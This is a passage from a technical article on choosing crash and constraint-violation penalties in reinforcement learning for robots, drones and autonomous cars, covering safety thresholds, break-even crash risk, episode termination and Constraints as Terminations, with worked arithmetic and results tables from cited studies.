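The proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, so a penalty can lower the value of doomed states without changing the value of safe ones. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the value of every state, so changing its estimate for one state can also change its estimates for others. Near the edge of the kernel, the true value can drop by hundreds of points between two almost identical states, and a network tends to smooth out that drop. If its estimates for doomed states are too high, the controller crosses the edge, and if its estimates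 for safe states are too low, the controller stays further away than it needs to. This is why Massiani and colleagues left open whether their result holds for trained networks.

Later experiments partly answer this question. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained some policies with a low penalty for violations and others with a high one, using soft actor-critic, a common algorithm. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a line that swung 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the other, a drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. For comparison, they trained a policy with a built-in safety filter, which has a formal guarantee as long as the model of the machine is exact. They trained each version ten times and tested every policy on 1,000 episodes.

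| Task | Version | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle | Safety filter | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Drone | Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Drone | Safety filter | 100% | 0.59 m |

The safety half of the theorem held almost completely for the trained policies. With the high penalty, the drone exceeded the ceiling in roughly one episode in a thousand, and never by more than 4 millimetres. Under the other half of the theorem, an optimal controller with a sufficient penalty should do at least as well as any other safe controller, including the one with the filter. But the policies trained with the high penalty had about twice the filtered controller's position error, and larger errors in speed and orientation.

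Soft actor-critic also departs from the theorem because it adds a bonus for choosing actions at random, with a weight called the temperature. The policy therefore gives every action some probability, including those that lead to a crash. In 2025, Massiani and colleagues extended their analysis to this case and found that no finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe, though a large enough penalty can make the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe, so an engineer can get a safe controller by always choosing that action after training. A higher temperature requires a larger penalty.

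The randomness bonus also helps keep the policy away from the edge of the kernel, because it rewards keeping many actions available and fewer actions are safe near the edge. Massiani and colleagues trained policies to make a pendulum lean towards an angle that its motor was too weak to hold, with a penalty of 90 for falling past 90 degrees. They then disturbed the pendulum with random torques of up to half the motor's maximum. Policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 kept it up in 16 per cent of episodes, while those trained at 1.0 kept it up in all of them.

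The results were less clear-cut for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Even with no disturbance, its policies avoided falling in 89 to 100 per cent of episodes on average, depending on the temperature. In some high-temperature runs, the robot stood still and collected its reward for staying upright.

### Penalties that are too large

If the penalty is too large, a robot may learn to stand still to avoid hitting a wall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the result of perfect training, whereas a real learner starts with a policy that often fails. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 10 points, standing still earns none, and an early policy crashes in half of its attempts. With a crash penalty of 5, an attempt earns 2.5 points on average, so training favours further attempts. With a penalty of 100, the average is −45, and an attempt scores better than standing still only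 once the policy succeeds more than about 91 per cent of the time. The best policy reaches the goal without crashing under either penalty, but under the larger one the learner may settle on standing still before finding it.

Some designers add a reward for moving. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car-like robot that loses 500 points for a crash and earns a small reward for speed and turning, to discourage it from freezing. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) uses a bonus of 0.02 per step for walking forward and a moderate penalty of 0.5 for touching a wall. With a stronger penalty the robot avoided walls and never learned to go through gaps, and with a weaker one it slid along the walls. But a doomed robot can usually collect a bonus for moving too, and as with the satellite, rewards in doomed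 states raise the penalty that safety requires.

Large penalties also make the values harder to learn. With a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 1 point per step, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 points. If the penalty is 2,150, a 1 per cent error in the estimated value of a crash is 21.5 points, more than twice that maximum. Training usually minimises squared errors, so the few crashes in the data can outweigh the small differences between good and mediocre actions. *CSPO* lists noisier updates and excessive caution among the effects of large penalty weights, and *ROSARL* (2023), which looks for the smallest adequate penalty when outcomes are random, adds longer training times.

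The evidence for small penalties is mixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) reports tests of a network trained to predict penalties for actions that a safety filter had to correct. On a quadrotor, only the larger penalty factors gave stable training. But on a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a small factor worked best.

### Choosing a number

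Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. Their formula is hard to use directly, because it requires the worst return inside a kernel that nobody has mapped. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar threshold that avoids this problem by assuming that a safe controller might earn the lowest possible reward forever. They charge a cost C at every step after a failure, and it has to satisfy

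C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards and H is the longest time to failure. For the 20-step shortcut with a discount factor of 0.99, C comes to 0.22 per step, which is worth about 22 points in total at the moment of failure. The small difference from 24.5 comes from how the two papers count steps.

Their algorithm updates C during training from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, so the designer only has to choose H. They set H to 10 steps for four simulated robots, and matched or beat the returns of several established safe-learning methods with far fewer violations during training. When they set C by hand, larger values reduced violations further but slowed learning. If the designer sets H to 10 but the shortcut really takes 20 steps, the penalty will be less than half of what it should be.

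The rest of Massiani and colleagues' advice aims to lower the threshold so that a modest penalty is enough. Rewarding states that are certainly safe and penalising states that are certainly doomed never raises the threshold. When one doomed state leads to another, they suggest penalising the earlier one. For a walking robot, that could mean penalising a lean from which it can't recover, rather than waiting until it hits the floor. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving the penalty from 50 steps after failure becomes unavoidable to 20 steps after lowers the threshold from about 2,150 to 82.

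## What a crash penalty means when some risk remains

The threshold in the previous section works because a safe controller never receives the failure penalty. But when noise can cause a crash whatever the controller does, as when a gust pushes a drone into a wall, every controller sometimes receives it. The size of the penalty then determines how much reward a controller has to gain to justify a given risk of crashing.

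### The break-even risk

Suppose finishing a task pays g points, a crash costs p points and ends the attempt, and standing still pays nothing. If an attempt crashes with probability q, its average return is (1 − q)g − qp. Attempting the task therefore beats standing still whenever

q < g / (g + p)

When the task reward g and the crash penalty p are both 100, the optimal controller makes the attempt at any crash risk below 50 per cent. If g stays at 100, lowering the break-even risk to 10 per cent takes a penalty of 900, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 9,900. A break-even risk of 1 in 10,000 takes a penalty of 999,900.

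Only the ratio of p to g matters, so a designer can make a higher crash risk worthwhile without changing the penalty. With a penalty of 9,900, doubling the reward for finishing from 100 to 200, perhaps to speed up learning, raises the break-even risk from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent.

With 90 metres left to fly, the racing drone described earlier could earn another 100 points, and a collision would lose it 10. If the crash came at once, flying on would score better on average than hovering at any risk below 91 per cent. Yet this drone never crashed in its simulated test flights. The break-even figure is the highest risk at which flying on is still worthwhile, and the reward still favours a safer flight that gives up few points.

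The crash rate usually depends on which way of finishing the controller chooses. Suppose a safe lap is worth 100 points and never ends in a crash, while a fast lap is worth 105 but crashes 2 per cent of the time. If the crash penalty is p, the fast lap's average return is 0.98 × 105 − 0.02p, or 102.9 − 0.02p, so it beats the safe lap unless the penalty exceeds 145. If the fast lap crashes only 0.2 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2,395 for the safe lap to have the higher return. Smaller risks take larger penalties to deter because the controller incurs the penalty less often.

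A real racer can also choose any speed in between. Suppose driving faster makes a lap worth 100 + x points, with a crash probability of 0.0008x², which again gives 2 per cent at x = 5. With a penalty of 100, the best choice of x has a crash risk of about 0.75 per cent. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the risk to about 1 in 3,900, and a penalty of 10,000 lowers it to about 1 in 330,000. The risk never reaches zero, because the first small gain in speed adds almost no risk. To get a particular crash rate, a designer has to know how risk grows with speed, which is mostly guesswork before training.

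### Crash rates implied by published driving rewards

The same arithmetic can be run backwards to calculate, from a given reward function, the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for published work on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully specified its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so they had to get the missing details from the researchers who wrote the papers. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions.

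For each reward function, Knox and colleagues compared three trips, ignoring discounting. The car either stays parked, reaches its destination, or drives normally until it crashes halfway. They first checked whether staying parked scores higher than a guaranteed crash, as it should under any sensible reward function, and seven of the nine functions failed.

This mistake is easy to make with rewards for progress. A reward function might give 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and subtract 40 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 40, so it finishes 10 points ahead of a parked car.

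For the functions that passed, the next step was to find the mixture of completed and crashed trips whose average return equals that of staying parked. If the mixture has r completed trips for every crash, the car covers (r + ½) × d kilometres per crash, where d is the length of the route and the ½ is for the crashed trip, which ends halfway. When a completed trip scores g, a crashed trip scores −p in total and a parked car scores 0, r is p/g. On a 10-kilometre route with g = p = 100, driving breaks even at one crash every 15 kilometres, and with the penalty of 999,900 this rises to one every 100,000 kilometres.

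Rearranging gives the penalty for any target of K kilometres per crash:

p = g × (K/d − ½)

For one crash per million kilometres on the same route, the penalty has to be about 10 million points.

None of the nine functions came close to human standards of driving safety. Knox and colleagues set a deliberately low bar by estimating how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old crashes in the United States. They multiplied the crash rate for that age group, the highest of any, by 37 to account for alcohol. Even under the strictest function, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed up to 4,666 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the other functions came from work on a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to the standards of real roads.

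These figures don't predict how often the trained cars crash. A trained car may crash far less often than its break-even rate, because fewer crashes still raise the return. Nearly all of the papers also used discounting in training, which changes the calculation. But wherever extra safety means less progress, a penalty this low favours progress.

Trial and error probably explains much of the problem. For eight papers, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards, and in every case they had adjusted the weights until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. This procedure selects penalties that are easy to train with and gives no reason to expect that they reflect an acceptable risk.

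Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic penalty would teach the car to stay parked, as in the previous section. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final penalty should be based on the risk that people are willing to accept, regardless of how well the current controller drives.

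A small experiment shows that changing the penalty relative to the reward can have large but uneven effects. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in a simple racing game. Under the default reward, the car gained 1 point for reaching a new place and lost 1 point for risky driving, such as leaving the track. They raised the penalty to 200 points and the gain to 1.4, so one instance of risky driving cancelled the points from about 143 new places.

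They trained three algorithms under each reward and tested each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. With proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, the car left the track 721 times under the default reward and 5 times under the new one, even though it drove for more than twice as long in total. With DDPG, the count fell only from 771 to 769. With DQN, the car never left the track under either reward.

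The new reward changed the weight given to a crash by the same amount for all three algorithms, so the weight alone can't explain the difference. It determines which controller is best, but training may not find that controller. Wu and colleagues also lengthened the training episodes from 700 steps to 1,200, which may have contributed to the improvement. The test episodes were short, averaging less than four seconds.

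### A penalty that no task reward can outweigh

A designer could look for a penalty so large that taking extra risk never improves the expected return, whatever the task rewards are, instead of choosing a penalty for each task. *ROSARL* calls this the Minmax penalty. Its theory covers undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability is well above zero.

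The size of the penalty depends on two properties of the task. The *diameter*, D, is the longest average episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability*, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, there is a largest difference, over all states, between their chances of ending safely. C is the smallest of these largest differences across all pairs. Pairs that are equally safe everywhere have to be left out, or C would be zero in any task with two safe routes. In a deterministic task each policy either fails or doesn't, so C is 1. As noise reduces the effect of the controller's actions, C falls towards 0.

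With R_min and R_max as the lowest and highest task rewards per step, the 2023 version of the paper gives the reward for entering an unsafe state as

R_unsafe = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C }

The calculation for the two laps generalizes. By taking more risk, a policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward. Its chance of ending safely falls by at least C, so its expected loss is at least C times the penalty. Once the penalty exceeds (R_max − R_min) × D / C, that loss is larger than any gain in task reward.

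The paper illustrates this with a chain-walk of four states: a start, a middle state, a goal beyond it, and an unsafe state next to the start. The controller loses 1 point at every step. At the start, a cautious action leads to the middle state and a careless one leads to the unsafe state, but with probability e each action has the other's effect. From the middle state, the controller reaches the goal with probability 1 − e at each step and otherwise stays in the middle state.

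Without noise, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only the usual 1 point, the optimal controller goes straight there, because failing in one step loses fewer points than reaching the goal in two. A penalty above 2 makes the cautious action better. The formula gives exactly this threshold, since D is 2 and C is 1.

With e at 0.25, the cautious action ends safely 75 per cent of the time and the careless one 25 per cent, so C is 0.5 and the formula gives a penalty of 4. That penalty is sufficient, but even the paper's own example needs less. This contradicts the 2023 theorem, according to which the figure is exact and any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The controller needs 1/0.75, or 1.33, steps on average to get from the middle state to the goal, so the safe route loses 2.33 points in all. Each action at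 the start only divides the odds between that route and the unsafe state, so the cautious action is better as soon as the penalty exceeds 2.33. Even the least favourable choice of step rewards between −1 and 0 raises the required penalty only to 2.83.

The later 2024 workshop poster for *ROSARL* corrects this. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards, and uses D and C only to place a lower and an upper bound on it. It also includes a theorem that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method for large problems is unlikely to exist.

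Most machines, such as a robot with continuous steering, present a more basic obstacle because they have policies whose chances of ending safely differ by arbitrarily small amounts. C is then zero and the formula gives no finite penalty, just as no finite penalty eliminated the risk for the racer that could choose any speed. A racing team might not want a penalty that enforces the safest policy anyway, because if every increase in speed adds a little risk, that policy is the slowest one that still finishes.

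### Estimating the penalty during training

In practice, the method replaces D and C with estimates of each state's value, which many learning algorithms already keep. A state's value is the return expected from that state onwards. This shortcut is central to *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the lead author of *ROSARL*. The paper sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values estimated so far. If the best state is estimated at 12 points and the worst at −3, the penalty for an unsafe step is 15. The designer has nothing to tune, and the method works with any base algorithm because it changes only the rewards.

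According to the 2023 paper, the range of estimated values can stand in for the diameter multiplied by the range of rewards, because that product is roughly the range of possible values. This leaves out the controllability, which amounts to assuming C = 1, as in a deterministic task. The method relies on feedback to make up for this. When noise causes a crash, the penalty lowers the estimated value of the states that led to it, which widens the range of values and makes the next penalty larger.

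For example, suppose the best state is worth 100 points and the worst state starts at 0, so the penalty starts at 100. Suppose also that the worst state leads to a crash half the time and to nothing otherwise. Its value then falls to −50, which raises the penalty to 150, which lowers the value to −75, and so on until the penalty settles at 200. By the break-even formula, a robot that can earn 100 points would still accept a one-in-three risk of crashing rather than stand still.

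The update rule sets no limit on the penalty when a crash is certain from some state. That state's value approaches minus the penalty, so the penalty rises from 100 to 200, then to 300, and keeps rising. The growth slows only because the controller visits such states less often as it learns. Most moving machines have states like this, including the cart near the end of its track. The previous section described how excessive penalties affect learning.

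### Lava and moving robots

*ROSARL* first tests the method on a small grid where the controller must walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The controller gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step. In the main test, a random move replaces the chosen one a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced controllers that walked into the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty fell between these extremes, with few failures and reasonably quick learning.

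When moves were fully reliable, a fairly small penalty kept the controller out of the lava. As slips became more common, the estimated penalty grew and the controller took longer, safer routes. It also failed more often, because it started next to the lava and could not recover from some slips, whatever the penalty.

The harder test uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A robot drives to a series of goals among fixed hazards, and touching a hazard ends the episode. TRPO, which is an ordinary learning algorithm, earned high returns but kept crashing, and so did two methods that limit a separate cost, one of them with an adjustable penalty weight. All three had learned to collect reward quickly over short, risky episodes. TRPO with the estimated penalty crashed far less often and still reached its goals, though it earned less reward.

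The comparison with ordinary TRPO mostly shows that the original penalty was too small. A collision subtracted 1 point in a task where returns reached around 10. An agent with 10 points still to earn does better on average by moving than by standing still, even at a crash risk of up to 91 per cent. A larger fixed penalty might have worked as well as the estimated one, but the experiment didn't test this on this task.

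The comparison was fairer to the methods with a cost limit, because the researchers set that limit to zero, the best setting they found. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 would permit a crash in every episode of this task.

In another test, the robot had to get around a single large hazard while random actions replaced up to half of its own. The failure rate and the returns hardly changed as the noise increased. But the layout was simple and left room for a wide detour.

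*ROSARL* also acknowledges that the method treats every unsafe state as equally bad, so breaking a vase is penalized as heavily as hitting a baby. It suggests scaling the penalty by severity. But the guarantee no longer holds for a reduced penalty, and the designer must again choose a penalty for each kind of damage.

The theory also requires failure to end the episode. In the standard version of the Safety Gym task, the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, and the method applied the full penalty at every step inside the hazard. During training, the robot broke the limit less often than under the other methods, but it struggled to earn any reward. A likely reason is that the method sizes the penalty to be applied only once. A robot that takes ten steps to cross a hazard receives it ten times, and each penalty also lowers the value estimates used to set the next one.

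## Ending the episode when a limit is broken

The designer chose the size of each penalty in the last two sections. Training can also penalise a violation by ending the episode, so the controller loses all the reward it could still have earned. This loss is the value of continuing, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose a cart could balance its pole forever and the discount factor is 0.99. If each step earns 1 point, continuing is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 points, so ending the episode by dropping the pole is equivalent to an explicit penalty of 100. If each step loses 1 point instead, dropping the pole avoids a loss of 100 points, so the best controller drops it immediately.

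In episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change which controller is best, because every controller receives it equally often. The constant does matter when violations end the episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, an extra point per step increases the return lost to termination by 100 points. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) credit earlier work with showing that a large enough constant makes the learned policy satisfy its constraints.

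Designers usually call this constant a survival bonus. A large bonus also rewards a controller for staying alive without doing anything useful. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) therefore tune the bonus together with the termination limits. For a slow inspection drone, they cut the speed limit that ends an episode when exceeded to a quarter of its usual value. They also cut the bonus from 0.05 to 0.01 per step to make training less likely to settle on a mediocre policy.

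### A drone that does better by crashing

A reward can change sign within the permitted region. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) train a small drone to hover at a target point. At every step, the drone gains a survival bonus of 4 and loses 30 times the square of its distance from the target in metres, plus smaller amounts for speed, rotation and abrupt commands. If it goes more than 0.6 metres from the target, it loses 100 points and the episode ends.

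When the smaller reward terms are zero, a drone that stays at distance d receives 4 − 30d² per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total for staying there forever is 100 times that amount.

| Distance from target | Reward per step | Value of staying | Value of an immediate crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4 | 400 | −100 |
| 0.30 m | 1.3 | 130 | −100 |
| 0.40 m | −0.8 | −80 | −100 |
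| 0.45 m | −2.08 | −207 | −100 |
| 0.55 m | −5.08 | −507 | −100 |

A drone stuck more than about 0.41 metres away therefore does better by crashing than by flying on.

A real drone at 0.45 metres can't crash immediately, because it first has to cover the 15 centimetres to the boundary. If that takes 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds, it loses roughly 60 points on the way, including the penalty for its speed. The whole manoeuvre then scores about −150, which is still better than −207.

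The incentive to crash doesn't affect a drone that can get back to the target, where up to 400 points are available. It matters when something holds the drone away, such as a wind it can't overcome, or when the policy hasn't yet learned to return. In the second case, training may teach the policy to leave the region before it discovers how to hover. Saj and colleagues' training evidently avoided this problem, since their final controller followed its paths accurately on a real drone, even with a load hanging from it.

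Without the survival bonus, crashing would be the better choice for a drone stuck only 18 centimetres from the target. To make flying on better than crashing everywhere inside the boundary, the designer would have to raise the bonus to 9.8 per step or the crash penalty to 680.

### Time-outs

Training episodes also end when time runs out. Saj and colleagues stop theirs after 5 seconds, or 250 steps. The learning algorithm has to treat a timeout differently from a failure.

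Most algorithms estimate the value of a state from the reward they have just observed and their current estimate for the next state, a procedure called *bootstrapping*. The target for the estimate is

y = r + γ × I × V(next state)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the current estimate. I is 0 if the episode ended in failure and 1 otherwise. After a failure, 0 is correct because no more reward can follow. After a time-out it is wrong, because a drone that hovers steadily at step 250 could have gone on hovering.

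*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as a common mistake to treat time-outs as real endings. It recommends keeping I at 1 when time runs out, so that the estimate includes the reward the controller would have earned later. If the task itself has a deadline, the controller should instead receive the remaining time as an input.

The size of the error depends on how often episodes time out. The cart that balances perfectly earns 1 point per step, for a total value of 100 points at a discount factor of 0.99. If the algorithm treats the time-out at step 500 as a failure, one step in 500 gets a target of 1 instead of 100. The network doesn't receive the time as an input, so it can't distinguish that step from the others, and its estimate settles at about 83. With episodes of 250 steps, it settles at about 72. The algorithm then underestimates how much return a real failure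 would lose.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that the correction significantly improved performance on simulated walking robots, particularly Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others.

The opposite mistake, treating a crash as a time-out, is worse for safety. The algorithm then adds an estimated value for the crashed state, as if the robot could carry on from there. No episode continues from a crash, so training never corrects that estimate, and ending the episode may not penalize the controller at all.

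### Racing without a collision penalty

If every step brings a large reward, ending the episode may be enough without an explicit penalty. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a racing drone to turn camera images directly into motor commands. The drone earns 5 points for each metre of progress towards the next gate and up to 30 for passing through it, falling from the maximum at the centre to zero at the edges. Hitting a gate ends the episode with a final reward of zero.

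An earlier racing controller with a similar reward also penalised hitting gates. Verraest and colleagues dropped that penalty because, in their experiments, such penalties hindered learning and had no benefit over termination alone. Their drone reached 21 metres per second in real flights, using only its onboard computer and sensors.

If the drone crashes, it loses all its future rewards, which are large. It makes 90 decisions a second and has a discount factor of 0.997. If it approaches its gates at 10 metres per second, it earns 50 points a second, so its future progress is worth about 185 points, not counting gate rewards.

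This implied penalty also grows as the drone improves. An untrained drone would soon crash anyway, so it has little future reward to lose, and a collision hardly discourages it from trying again. A fixed penalty applies in full from the first attempt, which can teach a learner to stand still, as an earlier section described. This difference may be why the explicit penalty hindered learning.

Even if a crash ends the episode, the policy with the highest expected return can still be risky. Suppose a drone earns 5 per cent more reward per second by flying faster, but has some chance of crashing at every step. At a discount factor of 0.997, flying faster has the higher expected return as long as the drone crashes less than once every 74 seconds on average. At a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold is once every 222 seconds. Such crash rates may be acceptable in a race of a few laps, but would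 not be for a delivery drone.

Verraest and colleagues also shaped behaviour by choosing what counts as a crash. Their drone takes off from a podium, and the simulator doesn't model contact with it, so they end the episode if the drone is within half a metre of the ground and either tilts by more than 60 degrees or descends faster than 1 metre per second. The drone learned to climb before accelerating forward. They also add invisible gates in front of and behind each real one, extending the collision zone to allow for the thickness of the frame and the size of the drone.

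### Losing part of the future reward

Ending the episode at every violation works poorly for a machine with many limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on joint torque, joint speed, foot impacts and posture. An untrained robot breaks at least one almost constantly. If each violation ended the episode, the robot would rarely receive any reward to learn from.

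Their method, Constraints as Terminations, takes away only part of the future reward, and takes more for larger violations. At each step it calculates a termination probability, δ:

δ = max over all constraints i of [ pᵢ × min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1) ]

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it stays within the limit. The scale mᵢ is a running average of the largest excess in each recent batch of training data. The designer sets pᵢ, the highest termination probability that exceeding limit i can cause.

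The algorithm then multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ and uses δ in place of the usual yes-or-no signal for termination. The target for the value estimate becomes

y = (1 − δ) × (r + γ × V(next state))

The simulated robot itself keeps moving, so it can learn how to get back within the limit. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same, which makes the method simpler than those that adjust a separate penalty weight for each constraint.

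For example, Solo-12 has a torque limit of 3 newton metres. If a joint applies 4, the running scale for the excess is 2, and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.25 × ½, or 0.125. If the robot could otherwise expect 100 points, this one violation lowers its expected return by 12.5. A robot that repeats the violation at every step loses an eighth of what remains each time, and its expected return falls to about 6.5.

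The running scale lets the designer combine limits with different units, such as newtons and radians, without setting a weight for each. The scale also shrinks as the largest violations shrink during training, so the same excess is penalized more heavily later on.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for what they call hard constraints, which cover collisions of the knees or body and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot can explore first and comply later. The name "hard" is a little misleading, because under the formula a violation with p at 1 removes all future reward only if it is at least as large as the running scale. A foot force slightly over the limit removes only a fraction of that reward.

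### Results on legged robots

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their method with three others in simulation on flat ground. One of the three, N-P3O, adds a penalty for violations to its training objective. They averaged the results over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at any violation | 0 | – |
| Graded terminations, p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
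| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The two versions with the heaviest penalties for violations learned nothing. The penalties removed the reward that the robot needed to learn to walk, although in principle a stricter penalty makes compliance more attractive.

They then tested three versions of the method on a real Solo-12, using an obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. One version rewarded the robot for following a commanded speed, and another treated any failure to follow it as a constraint violation. Both switched off the limits on posture and gait on rough ground, while the third kept them on. Each version made 160 attempts, spread over four trained policies and four obstacles (the stairs counted twice because the robot climbed them both forwards and sideways).

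| Version | Success overall | Success on sideways stairs | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Posture limits always on | 34.4% | 40.0% | 3.7% |

The first version of the policy often didn't attempt to climb the stairs sideways. Once following the commanded speed became a constraint, not attempting the climb also reduced future reward. The robot then succeeded twice as often but exceeded its torque limit more. Even in the result with the fewest torque violations, the robot was over the limit 0.5 per cent of the time, an average of 0.05 seconds in every 10 seconds of walking, so the method doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

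The third version did badly because a robot can't climb onto a platform while keeping its body level. The maximum in the formula may explain why this version also broke the torque limit more often. When an unavoidable tilt has already set δ, a proportionally smaller torque violation doesn't increase δ.

Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, applied the method to robots that learn by imitating recorded movements. They limited the force on each foot to 1.5 times body weight for a simulated humanoid, the H1, and to about body weight for Solo-12. Every version with the constraint broke the force limit less often than the same version without it. With the basic imitation method, the constraint cut the share of time over the limit from 0.72 to 0.02 per cent on the humanoid and from 0.66 to 0.04 per cent on Solo-12. These figures come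 from the best of five training runs.

The improvement did not extend to falls, which had no constraint. With the basic method, the humanoid fell in 1 of 4,096 episodes without the force limit and in 14 with it, but falls showed no clear trend across all the versions. The limit did carry over to a second policy, which directed the first one towards a target and had no constraints of its own.

On the real Solo-12, policies trained with the force limit moved more gently and didn't fall in 40 trials. Without the limit, the basic version jumped as it reached its target, and such movements sometimes shut down the motors. Policies that imitated a dog worked in simulation with and without the force limit, but none could keep its balance on the real robot. Stępień and colleagues suggest that the simulator didn't match the robot closely enough.

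### Penalties that fade when the robot breaks a limit

Constraints as Terminations assumes that rewards are never negative, but many robot rewards include negative terms, such as a penalty for using power. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) simulate a four-legged robot with an arm working under lunar gravity and explain why these terms cause problems.

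The method multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, so it shrinks penalties too. If δ is 0.25, a power penalty of 3 points falls to 2.25. When a robot breaks a hard limit and δ is 1, the penalty disappears, so using more power doesn't lower its reward. Power use rises with joint torque and speed, which the constraints are meant to limit, so the penalty is weakest when the robot moves most violently.

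If the total reward is negative, a robot can gain by breaking a limit, just as the stuck drone gained by crashing. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step for its task and loses 3 for power, a net loss of 2. At a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on without a violation is worth −200. A violation with δ at 0.25 improves this to −150.

To fix this, they make every reward term non-negative, so that a violation, which ends the episode, can only reduce the return. The penalty for power P becomes a bonus proportional to e^(−P/μ), where μ is half the motors' nominal peak power. The bonus is greatest at zero power and falls to 37 per cent of its maximum at half the peak power and to 14 per cent at the peak.

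The non-negative form removes any chance of gaining from the violation itself, as would a survival bonus large enough to keep the total reward above zero. It doesn't restore the full incentive to save power during a violation, because the method shrinks bonuses by the same factor as penalties. At a δ of 1, the amount of power the robot uses still makes no difference to its reward.

To test the constraints, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained one policy with all of them and another with only the hard ones, which forbade falls, contact with anything but the feet, and excessive foot forces. They ran each policy in 5,000 simulated episodes on easy ground and measured the share of time it spent over each limit.

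| Limit | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Leg posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Foot slip | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The policy with all the constraints broke no hard limit in any episode. This result is more informative than it would be under ordinary termination, because the simulation kept running after violations and could count them all. The experiment varied only the constraints, so it shows that they work but doesn't test the non-negative rule, which is justified by the algebra instead.

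The figure for body speed is high because the robot had 10 seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away at no more than 0.25 metres per second, so it could reach the furthest ones only by moving at the limit the whole time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accept this, and describe soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees. A policy will break such a constraint whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected loss from termination.

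### One scale for several phases

The running scale causes a different problem when a task has several phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) simulated a spacecraft that approaches a piece of tumbling debris, presses an arm against each side of it and stops its rotation. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while it holds the debris, but it has to move at about 0.1 metres per second during the approach.

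Suppose the lower limit applies throughout. The approach exceeds it by 0.09, and later violations are divided by that amount. If the spacecraft then drifts 0.01 over the limit while holding the debris, the ratio is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. With p at 0.25, δ is about 0.03, so the constraint has little effect in the phase the designer wrote it for.

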